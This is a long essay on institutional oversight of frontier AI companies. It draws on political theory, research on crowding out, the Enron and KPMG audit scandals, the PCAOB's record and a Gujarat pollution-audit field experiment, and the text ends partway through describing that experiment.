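# Overseeing frontier AI developers without trusting them: what watchdogs, ombudsmen and contestation rights have achieved

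## What it means to oversee a developer without trusting it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. At the end of 2026 the leading ones include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Overseeing such a company means finding out, from outside, what it does about the dangers of its models, and being able to make it change its behaviour when it does too little. Much of the oversight so far has depended on the company's cooperation, because the developer writes its own safety rules, runs most of the tests and decides what to publish. The alternative is oversight that would still work if the developer were careless or dishonest. Political theorists call this institutionalised distrust, meaning rules and offices that routinely check a powerful party, whatever its character. Accounting firms, aircraft makers, government departments and states with nuclear programmes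 have been subject to such checks for decades, with mixed results, and their record is the best evidence on what might work for AI.

The case for overseeing AI developers without trusting them rests on a conflict of interest and an information asymmetry, and it holds even if the people at these companies are honest. A developer gains money and standing by releasing a model, and it also judges whether the model is safe enough to release. It knows far more about its own conduct than any overseer does, because it has the records of training, failed tests and undisclosed incidents. Either problem alone would be manageable. If outsiders could see everything, the conflict of interest would matter less, because they could check for themselves. They could also simply ask a developer that had no stake in the answer. When both problems are present, the developer's answers are unreliable and difficult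 to check.

### Distrust as a design assumption

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the idea in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He argued that whoever designs a government should assume every man is a knave who pursues only private interest, and should arrange the offices so that this interest serves the public anyway. Otherwise, he wrote, citizens can rely only on the good will of their rulers, which means they "have no security at all."

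Hume knew that most people are not knaves, and thought it odd that the maxim of presuming everyone a knave could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained that honour restrains people much less when they act in a large group, because each is sure of his own side's approval and soon learns to despise the other side's complaints. And where a body decides by majority, a self-interested majority is enough to make it behave as if it had no honest members. Similarly, an engineer at a company who would never hide a hazard from a neighbour may still go along with a release date that every colleague supports, and may come to see outside critics as opponents. So the decency of a developer's staff, even where it is real, is weaker evidence about the developer than it seems.

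Later in the essay, Hume asked why the House of Commons did not take over the other parts of government, though it had the power to. He answered that the interest of the Commons as a body ran against the interest of its members, many of whom hoped for offices from the Crown. Opponents called this patronage corruption, and Hume thought some degree of it necessary. Outsiders can similarly restrain an organisation through members whose interests differ from its own, which is the reasoning behind protecting whistleblowers. But offering attractive jobs is also one of the main ways a company can make its overseers more lenient.

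Alexander Hamilton later adopted Hume's maxim, and James Madison set out in *The Federalist 51* (1788) how to design offices around it. Officials who check one another should have as little say as possible in one another's appointment. They should also not depend on one another for their pay, or their independence in everything else "would be merely nominal." They need legal powers to resist encroachment and personal motives to use them, in proportion to the attack they can expect. Madison made an exception to the appointment rule for judges. Because judges need unusual qualifications, they should be appointed by whichever method best finds qualified people, and permanent tenure will soon end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. An AI inspectorate that has to recruit from the industry it inspects could also give its inspectors permanent tenure.

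Madison also doubted that a single guardian, independent of everyone, offered much protection, because it might side with the oppressor or turn against all parties. He thought many separate interests were safer, and he saw the policy of setting rival interests against each other throughout human affairs, "private as well as public." Constitutional lawyers mostly applied it only to public affairs, but the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1997) argued for extending the separation of powers to business, so that power inside a company is divided as well.

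Two later writers thought that building distrust into institutions helps people to trust. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, argued that democracies breed a culture of trust by institutionalising distrust at many levels; people can more safely trust an official when courts and elections protect them if they turn out to be wrong. Braithwaite (1998) argued that more trust creates more opportunities to betray it, so a society should build distrust deep into its institutions to let people trust one another freely in daily life. On both accounts, an honest party gains from the checks. Outside readers currently have little means of telling a frontier developer that takes great care from one that only claims to, because both can publish much the same documents.

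Theorists of democracy have added a role for the public. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), held that people are free when nobody can interfere with them arbitrarily. He argued that this freedom depends on people always being able to contest decisions, and that consent at elections cannot secure it. To contest a decision, people need stated reasons to argue against, a channel for objections and a forum that gives them a proper hearing. Pierre Rosanvallon, in *Counter-Democracy* (2006), described how citizens exercise power between elections by watching those who govern, which he called vigilance, and by denouncing and evaluating them. He warned that a public that only watches and blocks can end up unable to build anything. Pettit's conditions are hard for the public to meet with AI developers. When a developer decides in private that a model is safe enough, outsiders have no stated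 reasons to argue against, and often don't know that it has made a decision.

### From the overseers of AI to its developers

The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) brought this tradition to AI governance in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. Laux was writing about the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which required effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems but didn't explain how to achieve it. Laux distinguished overseers who shape a decision as it happens, such as a doctor using a diagnostic system, from overseers who correct decisions afterwards, such as auditors. Both kinds may lack the necessary skill or have bad incentives. For instance, an auditor may go easy on a developer to be hired again. Laux condensed Sztompka's dozen democratic principles into six for designing the overseers' roles.

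In Laux's scheme, the human overseer is the distrusted party, and the developer is mostly a partner that has to build systems people can oversee. The table compares Laux's use of each principle with what it would require if the developer were the distrusted party.

| Principle | For human overseers, in Laux | For a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show, with experiments where possible, that the overseers can do the job | The developer has to show that a model is safe enough, and someone else checks the evidence |
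| Periodical mandates | Rotate auditors so that they do not live on repeat commissions | The developer stays, so rotation applies to the auditors and inspectors assigned to it |
| Collective decisions | Let several people decide, and at least three if pooling their judgement is to improve it | Extra signatures inside one company add little; some deciders must come from outside |
| Limited powers | Let overseers of similar skill check one another | The company that builds a model does not alone test it and clear it for release |
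| Justiciability and accountability | Give affected people appeals, and possibly claims for damages | Outsiders can challenge a safety decision before anyone has suffered harm |
| Transparency | Publish how the oversight works and how well it performs | Overseers get access by right, because otherwise the developer picks what they see |

The row on collective decisions changes most. Laux, following Braithwaite, used the example of a jury, where twelve jurors are harder to corrupt than one. But jurors are strangers, and Hume's point about groups applies to people who share an employer.

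The balance between skill and incentives changes too. A doctor supervising a diagnostic system may know too little about it, but a frontier developer knows more about its models than anyone else, so the shortage of skill is on the side of whoever checks the developer. Laux expected all six principles to improve incentives but was much less sure that they would improve skill, and noted that rotation may damage it because a new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. Laux reached these expectations by reasoning and did not test them. If they are right, the principles help least with skill, which is where the oversight of frontier developers most needs help.

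### The mechanisms, and how overseers go soft

A watchdog is a standing body that inspects a powerful party and reports on it. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints and recommends remedies but usually cannot order them. A contestation right is an outsider's legal right to challenge a decision and get an answer from someone other than the person or body that made it. The three can overlap. An ombudsman may publish reports on their own initiative, as a watchdog does, and a complaint to an ombudsman may be the closest thing a citizen has to a contestation right.

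Overseers also differ in what prompts them to act. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compared police patrols with fire alarms. An overseer on patrol inspects a sample of the activity on its own initiative, looking for trouble. One that relies on alarms sets up rules and channels through which others can complain, and acts when they do. The paper argued that the United States Congress had sensibly preferred alarms, because they take less effort on its part, leave much of the searching to the people affected and direct attention to the problems that voters care about. This was a reply to critics who had accused Congress of neglecting its duty to oversee the executive agencies.

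That reasoning depends on somebody being able to notice the problem. A farmer knows when an agency has refused a payment, but hardly anyone outside a frontier developer can know that a test result was worse than the published summary suggests, or that staff are already using a dangerous model internally. The people who could raise the alarm are mostly employees, who have something to lose by doing so. Alarms can work well for harms that users notice, such as a wrongly closed account, but hidden and severe risks require patrols as well.

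Either kind of overseer can be captured, which means it comes to serve the interests of the party it oversees. The most obvious form of capture is financial. In a client-pays audit, the audited company selects and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by finding too much. Career prospects have a similar but less direct effect when an inspector on a public salary hopes for a job at the company under inspection. Economists have modelled both as a side deal between overseer and overseen, but the two sides don't need to strike an actual bargain, because the inspector can guess what a future employer would like.

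An overseer may also depend on the watched party for information. If an outside tester needs the developer's consent to get access to a model, it risks losing future access by writing a harsh report. The last form, a shared outlook, is the hardest to detect. Overseers and developers' staff may have studied in the same places and may sincerely agree about which risks are serious and which critics are worth hearing. Rules about fees and a waiting period before an inspector may join the industry do little about dependence on information and nothing about a shared outlook. An oversight body can therefore pass every formal test of independence and still see the developer much as the developer sees itself.

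### Why promises are not enough

Frontier developers have made many of their safety promises in safety frameworks, their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Some state laws now require large developers to publish one. But the developer writes the framework and can usually rewrite it, and developers have changed several commitments that became expensive to keep.

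In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 it dissolved the team responsible, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

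Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. Its September 2023 framework had committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

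Not all of these cases were broken promises. OpenAI broke its computing pledge, if Fortune's sources were right. In the other cases, the companies revised their commitments openly and gave reasons. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. Google pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead it. OpenAI said that before making any adjustment it would satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and that it would announce the change publicly. The developers can fairly add that they wrote the early frameworks before anyone knew how to measure the dangers, so a ban on revision would have locked in mistakes. Critics who punish every revision also give an advantage to companies that never promised anything.

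Much of this is persuasive as a defence of the people involved, but it does not help anyone who was relying on the promise. If competition can force a well-meaning company to give up a commitment, then good intentions are not enough to secure it, and a better-intentioned company in the same market would face the same pressure. The argument about competitors therefore supports a rule that binds all of them and that none can amend alone. An outsider also has trouble telling an honest revision from a convenient one, because the evidence that would distinguish them is inside the company.

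### The objection that control spoils good conduct

Economists who studied motivation have made a serious case against this kind of oversight. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, Bruno Frey (1997) warned that rules written for knaves damage the good will of everyone else. If that is right, a developer that now does more than required might respond to inspectors by doing the minimum.

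*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) sets out how outside control could weaken the motivation of someone who does a thing for its own sake. The control supplies another reason to act, so the person's own reason becomes superfluous and fades. People may also take the control as a sign that nobody noticed their good will, which hurts their self-esteem. According to the theory, outside intervention weakens motivation when people experience it as controlling and strengthens it when they experience it as supportive. Having a part in making the decision helps, while close contact between the controller and the controlled makes the damage worse.

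The economist Samuel Bowles argued that policies designed for selfish citizens can backfire, using day-care centres in Haifa as an example. When six centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the small fine as the price of being late.

Frey and colleagues used tax records from the 26 Swiss cantons for 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer. In the cantons with the least, it was four points above the average. The estimates controlled for how often the authorities audited taxpayers and how heavily they fined them, and neither had a statistically significant effect. This is decent evidence that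 people cheat less under rules they helped to make, although cantons differ in many ways that a regression of this size cannot capture. It is much weaker evidence that auditing makes people dishonest, since more audits were associated, if anything, with less concealment.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of control itself in a 2006 laboratory study. One player, the agent, received 120 units of experimental money and chose how much to pass to another player, the principal, who got two units for each one passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum transfer or leave the agent free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 units, in separate groups of 140, 144 and 134 participants. A purely selfish agent passes on only what the principal enforces, so on the standard view a principal should always impose the minimum.

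At minimums of 5 and 10, a clear majority of agents passed on less when controlled than when free, and principals who used control earned less on average. At 20, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Weak control offends agents as much as strong control but secures much less, as an invented example shows. Suppose a generous agent would pass on 30 units if free but only 12 under a minimum of 5. Each unit passed counts double for the principal, who therefore loses 36. A selfish agent who moves from 0 to 5 brings the principal 10, so it takes four such agents to make up for one who feels insulted. With a minimum of 20, the selfish agent brings in 40, and the generous one can pass on at most 10 fewer, a loss of 20 to the principal.

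One variation of the experiment matters more for law than the main result does. When the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 themselves, leaving the principal no choice, the negative effect vanished. The agents had apparently been reacting to the principal's decision to distrust them. A statutory rule for all frontier developers is closer to this variation, while a special inspection that an official orders for one company is closer to the original game.

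The main result also proved fragile. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the two low-minimum versions three times, with 364 students in Jena and Trento and the original study's software. It mostly found small hidden costs, which rarely outweighed the benefit of control. Yet in a questionnaire about imaginary workplaces, the same students reported clearly lower motivation under control, as people had in the original study. In a further experiment, 228 participants received a flat fee whatever they chose, and there the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. People seem to resent control more freely when acting on the resentment costs them no money. That is a reason for some caution when a company with billions at stake predicts that oversight will weaken its commitment to safety. Frey's survey of a broader literature, covering laboratory and field studies,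 found compelling evidence that crowding out exists and can in particular cases outweigh the ordinary effect of incentives. So the effect is probably real, but its size depends a good deal on the setting.

Defenders of strict rules argue, as Frey and colleagues acknowledge, that where the worst conduct does disproportionate harm, designers should plan for the worst case and not for average behaviour. Even for AI, this does not fully answer the objection that distrust can crowd out good conduct. Suppose an unchecked developer would conceal a serious hazard 5 per cent of the time, and resentment of inspectors raises the figure to 8 per cent. If the inspectors catch half of the concealed hazards, 4 per cent get through and the checks have helped. If they catch a quarter, 6 per cent get through and the public is worse off than with no inspectors. These figures are invented, but whatever the figures,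 and however large the harm, checks help only if they catch more concealment than they provoke. The objection is therefore strongest against weak oversight. Frey concluded that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation while still conveying trust.

Braithwaite replies that the institution should assume the worst, by giving inspectors powers and sending them out, while the inspectors themselves should treat the people they meet as probably honest. Braithwaite and Makkai examined this with data on Australian nursing homes, which inspectors checked against standards for quality of care. Compliance improved after encounters in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai recommended starting with dialogue and trust and escalating to punishment when a home abuses that trust. Braithwaite calls this the regulatory pyramid, with persuasion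 at its broad base and the harshest sanctions, such as loss of a licence, at the tip. Sztompka similarly argues that institutional distrust does most to support trust when it remains a kind of insurance that people draw on sparingly, after significant breaches.

The nursing homes are better evidence for AI than the student games because they are real organisations under real inspection. But an inspector walking through a nursing home can see a bedsore or a locked fire door, and so learn fairly soon that trust was misplaced, which is harder at a frontier developer. Escalation after abuse only works if the abuse is discovered. For a frontier developer, the sparing use that Sztompka recommends therefore suits punishments much better than inspections, which have to be routine to uncover breaches.

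Distrust may also spread beyond institutions. Ahrens, in a dissertation on the political thought of *The Federalist*, argues that it can become distrust among citizens, as it has between supporters of the two American parties. In a study of HIV clinics, the sociologist Carol Heimer found that monitors who were supposed to apply the same rules to everyone sometimes did so disrespectfully during visits, and that the rules had built-in biases favouring those already privileged. Heavy verification requirements for AI could likewise favour the largest companies, which can afford a compliance department.

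The remedies for crowding out also conflict with the remedies for capture. Frey's work suggests letting the developer help write the rules, since people follow rules better when they had a say in them. Braithwaite's suggests patient dialogue in which inspectors and managers come to know one another. Both give the developer more chances to influence how its overseers think, and an inspector who has spent three years in friendly conversation with a company may be slower than others to notice that it has changed.

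## Auditors chosen and paid by the company: Enron and after

Every company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish yearly accounts and have an outside accounting firm examine them. Investors rely on that firm's opinion, but the company picks the firm and pays it.

In a client-pays audit, the company's managers first draw up the accounts. The auditor works out where errors are most likely or would matter most, then tests a sample of transactions and internal controls in those areas. If it finds mistakes, it proposes corrections, and the managers may reply that the mistakes are immaterial, meaning too small to affect an investor's decision. The managers then sign a letter confirming what they have told the auditor, and a partner of the audit firm signs the opinion. An unqualified opinion means the auditor considers the accounts fair in all material respects. Afterwards,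 the company decides whether to hire the same firm again.

### What Andersen knew and what it signed

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the country, audited Enron, an energy trader in Houston. Andersen gave Enron an unqualified opinion for every year from 1985 through 2000, according to *Arthur Andersen and Enron case* (2007). In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, which made it Andersen's second-largest American client, according to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

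In the summer of 2000 Arthur Levitt, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, proposed barring audit firms from taking consulting fees from the companies they audited. *When In Doubt, Shred It* (2002), a hostile opinion piece in CounterPunch, recounts how the accounting industry fought and defeated the proposal. The SEC settled for a weaker rule requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

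Andersen had given way to Enron before. It proposed corrections to the 1997 accounts and dropped them as immaterial when Enron declined to make them. The corrections came to nearly half of that year's net income. Andersen later explained that it had measured them against Enron's normal earnings, because one-off charges had depressed the 1997 figure.

The larger problem was Enron's special-purpose entities, separate companies that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its own accounts. Enron's chief financial officer ran some of them, so he acted for both sides in their deals with Enron. His role was one of the main worries when Andersen's partners met on 5 February 2001 to discuss Enron, but they decided to keep it as a client. According to CNNMoney (2002), an internal e-mail listed the fees, which could reach $100 million, as a primary consideration and added that Andersen had the right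 people and processes in place. On 23 February Enron (2001) sent Andersen the managers' letter for the audit of the 2000 accounts, and Andersen signed its opinion. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed from Enron matters one of its accounting experts, who had objected to Enron's methods.

That autumn Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, its 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, and 59,000 stockholders lost almost everything they had invested. Andersen dismissed the partner in charge of the audit, saying he had called a meeting in October to organise the disposal of Enron documents after the SEC had asked for information. He told congressional investigators that he had received an Andersen e-mail that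 month reminding staff of the policy on disposing of documents.

Laux distinguishes overseers who lack skill from overseers who have bad incentives, and Andersen's main problem was its incentives. Its partners had identified the danger ten months before Enron's bankruptcy, so a more skilled auditor would not have helped much. The partners needed an incentive strong enough to outweigh the fees and make them act on what they knew.

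### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a huge accounting fraud at another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom. Until then the large accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another's work. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and passed it.

The act replaced this with a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. It also sets auditing standards and can punish firms that break them. Its funding comes mainly from a levy on listed companies, so the audit firms it inspects cannot cut it off. But the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget.

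Congress also changed the relationship between auditor and client:

- An audit firm may no longer sell its audit clients bookkeeping, financial computer systems, internal auditing and several other services. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.
- The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years. The firm itself can stay indefinitely.
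- A committee of independent directors, and no longer the managers, hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work.
- The chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify the accounts, and risk up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify false ones.

The client still selects and pays the auditor. Giving an audit committee that decision is a real improvement, because it takes the decision away from the managers whose figures the auditor examines. But the committee's members sit on the company's board, are paid by the company and rely on its managers for much of their information. American auditors therefore still fail both of Madison's tests, on appointment and on pay.

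In the act, Congress also ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms periodically, and the PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011. Audit firms and many of their clients objected that a new auditor needs years to understand a large company. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped the idea. The European Union adopted a rule in 2014 that requires listed companies to change firms, generally after ten years, though the company still chooses the new firm.

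### Two decades of inspections

PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and interview the staff. Their most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the firm signed its opinion without sufficient evidence. The table gives the percentage of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The figures come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) and Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value.

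| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (US) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO (US) | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton (US) | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Other US firms, inspected yearly | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside them | 81% | 76% | 58% |

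Before the recent fall, the Big Four's rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in 2022, according to Ho (2025), in *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. More than twenty years after Enron, inspectors found that about a quarter of the audits they examined at the largest firms lacked the evidence to support the auditor's opinion.

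These rates overstate how common deficiencies are across all audits, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects for their risk and only some at random. A deficiency also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* makes this point on behalf of the audit industry, noting that there was only one restatement among 312 audits reviewed in 2025. But companies restate their accounts only when somebody has found the error, and Enron restated nothing until the autumn in which it collapsed.

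Deficiency rates are also a poor measure of whether inspection works, because they depend on how strict the inspectors are. Researchers have therefore looked at other outcomes. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to PCAOB inspection with those whose auditors were in countries that refused it. Companies with auditors open to inspection received more warnings that they might not survive and more reports of weak internal controls, and showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more. Both results favour public inspection, though they rest on indirect measures of quality.

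The evidence for rotating partners is weaker. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using PCAOB data, found little sign that a new partner improved audits in the United States. In China, Clive Lennox and colleagues (2014) found that auditors made more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. A partner who knows a successor will soon read the file has a reason to be careful. That benefit may be smaller when the successor belongs to the same firm and wants to keep the same client.

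### How KPMG obtained the inspectors' list

A firm can lower its deficiency rate by doing better audits or by learning which audits inspectors will review. KPMG had done badly in several rounds of inspections and had made improving its results a priority. It hired two people away from the PCAOB. According to prosecutors, one of them, an inspections leader recruited in 2015, had passed KPMG confidential information while still at the PCAOB (Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, 2024). After the move, a former colleague at the PCAOB supplied more.

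Senior KPMG staff used the list of inspections planned for 2016 to review and revise the working papers of the chosen audits, although KPMG had already issued its opinions on those companies. The SEC found in an order that this brought a "substantial improvement" in the 2016 inspection results. The inspectors could not tell from the files that the improvement was false. The scheme came out in 2017, after a KPMG partner who had been told of an inspection in advance reported the tip within the firm.

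KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million. The settlement also covered cheating in training exams, some of which an earlier SEC order had required after failed audits. Staff had shared answers and lowered the pass mark on a server, so some passed with less than a quarter of their answers right, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

Courts convicted six people of federal fraud charges, but all six convictions had been undone by March 2024. The wire fraud statute protects property, and after recent rulings prosecutors accepted that a regulator's inspection plans are not property. Several defendants had already served their sentences. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reports that all six were barred from practising before the SEC and that most lost or gave up their accounting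 licences. The PCAOB tightened access to its data and set up an ethics tip line, while KPMG moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice and added independent directors to its board.

The KPMG case shows capture through jobs in its most direct form, and it took only two recruits and one contact who stayed at the PCAOB. It also shows that inspecting samples depends heavily on secrecy. The PCAOB gave firms no say in which audits it inspected, but this stopped protecting the inspections once KPMG knew the selection in advance. An inspector of AI developers has the same weakness if it announces which tests it will run or which records it will read. Legislators could close the gap in the criminal law by making it an offence to leak or use an inspection plan.

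### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). A new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 and by June was planning to revamp both the inspection programme and a new standard on audit firms' quality control, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. The board completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27 per cent fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement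 Activity*.

The board still inspected 143 audit firms in 2025, down from 171 the year before, and examined parts of 780 audits. In June 2026 it reported that 66 per cent of the brokerage-firm audits it had inspected were deficient, and Logothetis wants a permanent inspection programme for brokerage auditors by early 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

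This history makes the latest figures for the Big Four hard to interpret. Inspectors found deficiencies in about 20 of 256 audits in 2025, compared with about 50 of 255 in 2024. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article puts the odds that chance produced the fall at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, about double the actual one. It also notes that the four firms' reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had carried the same date. Firms have 30 days to contest a draft report with the board, and can then appeal to the SEC. The article suggests that the board struck out findings its staff had proposed, but describes this as speculation.

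EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and people. The odds rule out luck, but better audits, gentler inspectors or an easier sample could each explain the falling rates. The other rows of the table do not settle the question. The smaller American firms that the board inspects yearly improved even more, from 52 to 18 per cent, which suggests that the board was not favouring only the Big Four. General leniency would explain that, but it fits badly with the slight rise among foreign firms in global networks. Regulators worldwide also reported slightly more findings in their 2025 survey, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Logothetis said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still working to identify the causes.

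Better audits probably account for some of the fall, since the rate was already dropping under the previous board. Outsiders can't tell how much, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential. Publishing both after a delay would show whether the staff had found fewer problems or the board had removed more of them. It would be unwise to copy this confidentiality into a law on AI inspections.

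### Would reputation and liability do the job?

Defenders of client-paid audits argue that an auditor's business depends mostly on its reputation. In the standard version of the argument, from the economist Linda DeAngelo (1981), an audit firm with many clients has more to lose from a scandal than it can gain by pleasing one of them, so large firms should be the hardest to influence. Investors can also sue an auditor whose negligence cost them money.

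Andersen fits this theory poorly. Enron's $52 million was well under 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it should have resigned or refused to sign. But the partners who handled Enron depended on that client for far more of their careers than the firm did for its income. All of a firm's partners share the damage to its reputation, so those deciding about one client may not feel the full loss.

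Andersen's eventual penalty was as severe as the theory could require. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but Andersen's reputation was too damaged for it to recover, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. About 28,000 employees lost their jobs, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The penalty came only after investors had lost their money.

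Andersen's end also made the threat less believable for the remaining firms. Only four can now audit the largest companies, so destroying another would leave many clients with hardly any choice. In 2005 the Justice Department settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million, without a trial. KPMG is still one of the Big Four, even though it went through the inspection scandal and three banks that it audited failed within two months in 2023. A 2025 report by US senators bluntly criticised its role, according to *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*.

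Reputation and liability probably make auditors more careful, particularly about errors that will soon be discovered. Both work only when failures come to light and can be traced to the auditor. False accounts are often discovered because a company that invents its profits eventually runs short of cash. An unsafe AI model may show no sign of trouble for years, and damages for the worst harm it could do might exceed what any auditor could pay. The case for relying on reputation and lawsuits to keep auditors careful is therefore weaker for AI than for accounting, where they failed to prevent Enron.

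The American record supports adding a public inspector when companies pay their own auditors, but it cannot show how much the payment itself matters, because Congress never changed who pays. A randomised trial among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who paid the auditors.

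## A field experiment on auditor independence in Gujarat

Gujarat has about 5 per cent of India's people, and in the mid-2000s it produced 19 per cent of the country's registered manufacturing output. Three of India's five most polluted rivers run through it. In 1996 the state's High Court, responding to complaints that inspectors were not enforcing pollution limits, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which economists changed the terms of these audits for about half of the factories and measured the effects on the audit reports and on pollution.

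### How the old audits worked

Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, as American companies do. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, took samples of waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under safeguards added by the court, the board had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm also had to leave a client after three years, a much stricter limit than the European Union sets for accountants.

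The safeguards achieved little. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 on average, and auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The board considered the reports useless and gave them only a formal review. Factory owners then asked the High Court to scrap the requirement, arguing that the board did nothing with the reports, but they lost the case.

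To find out how false the reports were, the researchers had engineering colleges remeasure the same pollutants at a sample of these plants, at the same spots and without warning. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants within the limit, including 73 per cent in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

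The colleges' readings did not bunch just under the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply or if officials had set the limit where most plants already were. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure. Across all eight pollutants the researchers analysed, auditors reported about 84 per cent of readings as compliant, while the colleges found 56 per cent.

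### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that wanted to take part, and the plant had to use it.
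- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported. This covered the cost of sampling and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings without notice, typically about ten days after the audit. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this type, so they had no clients among them.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

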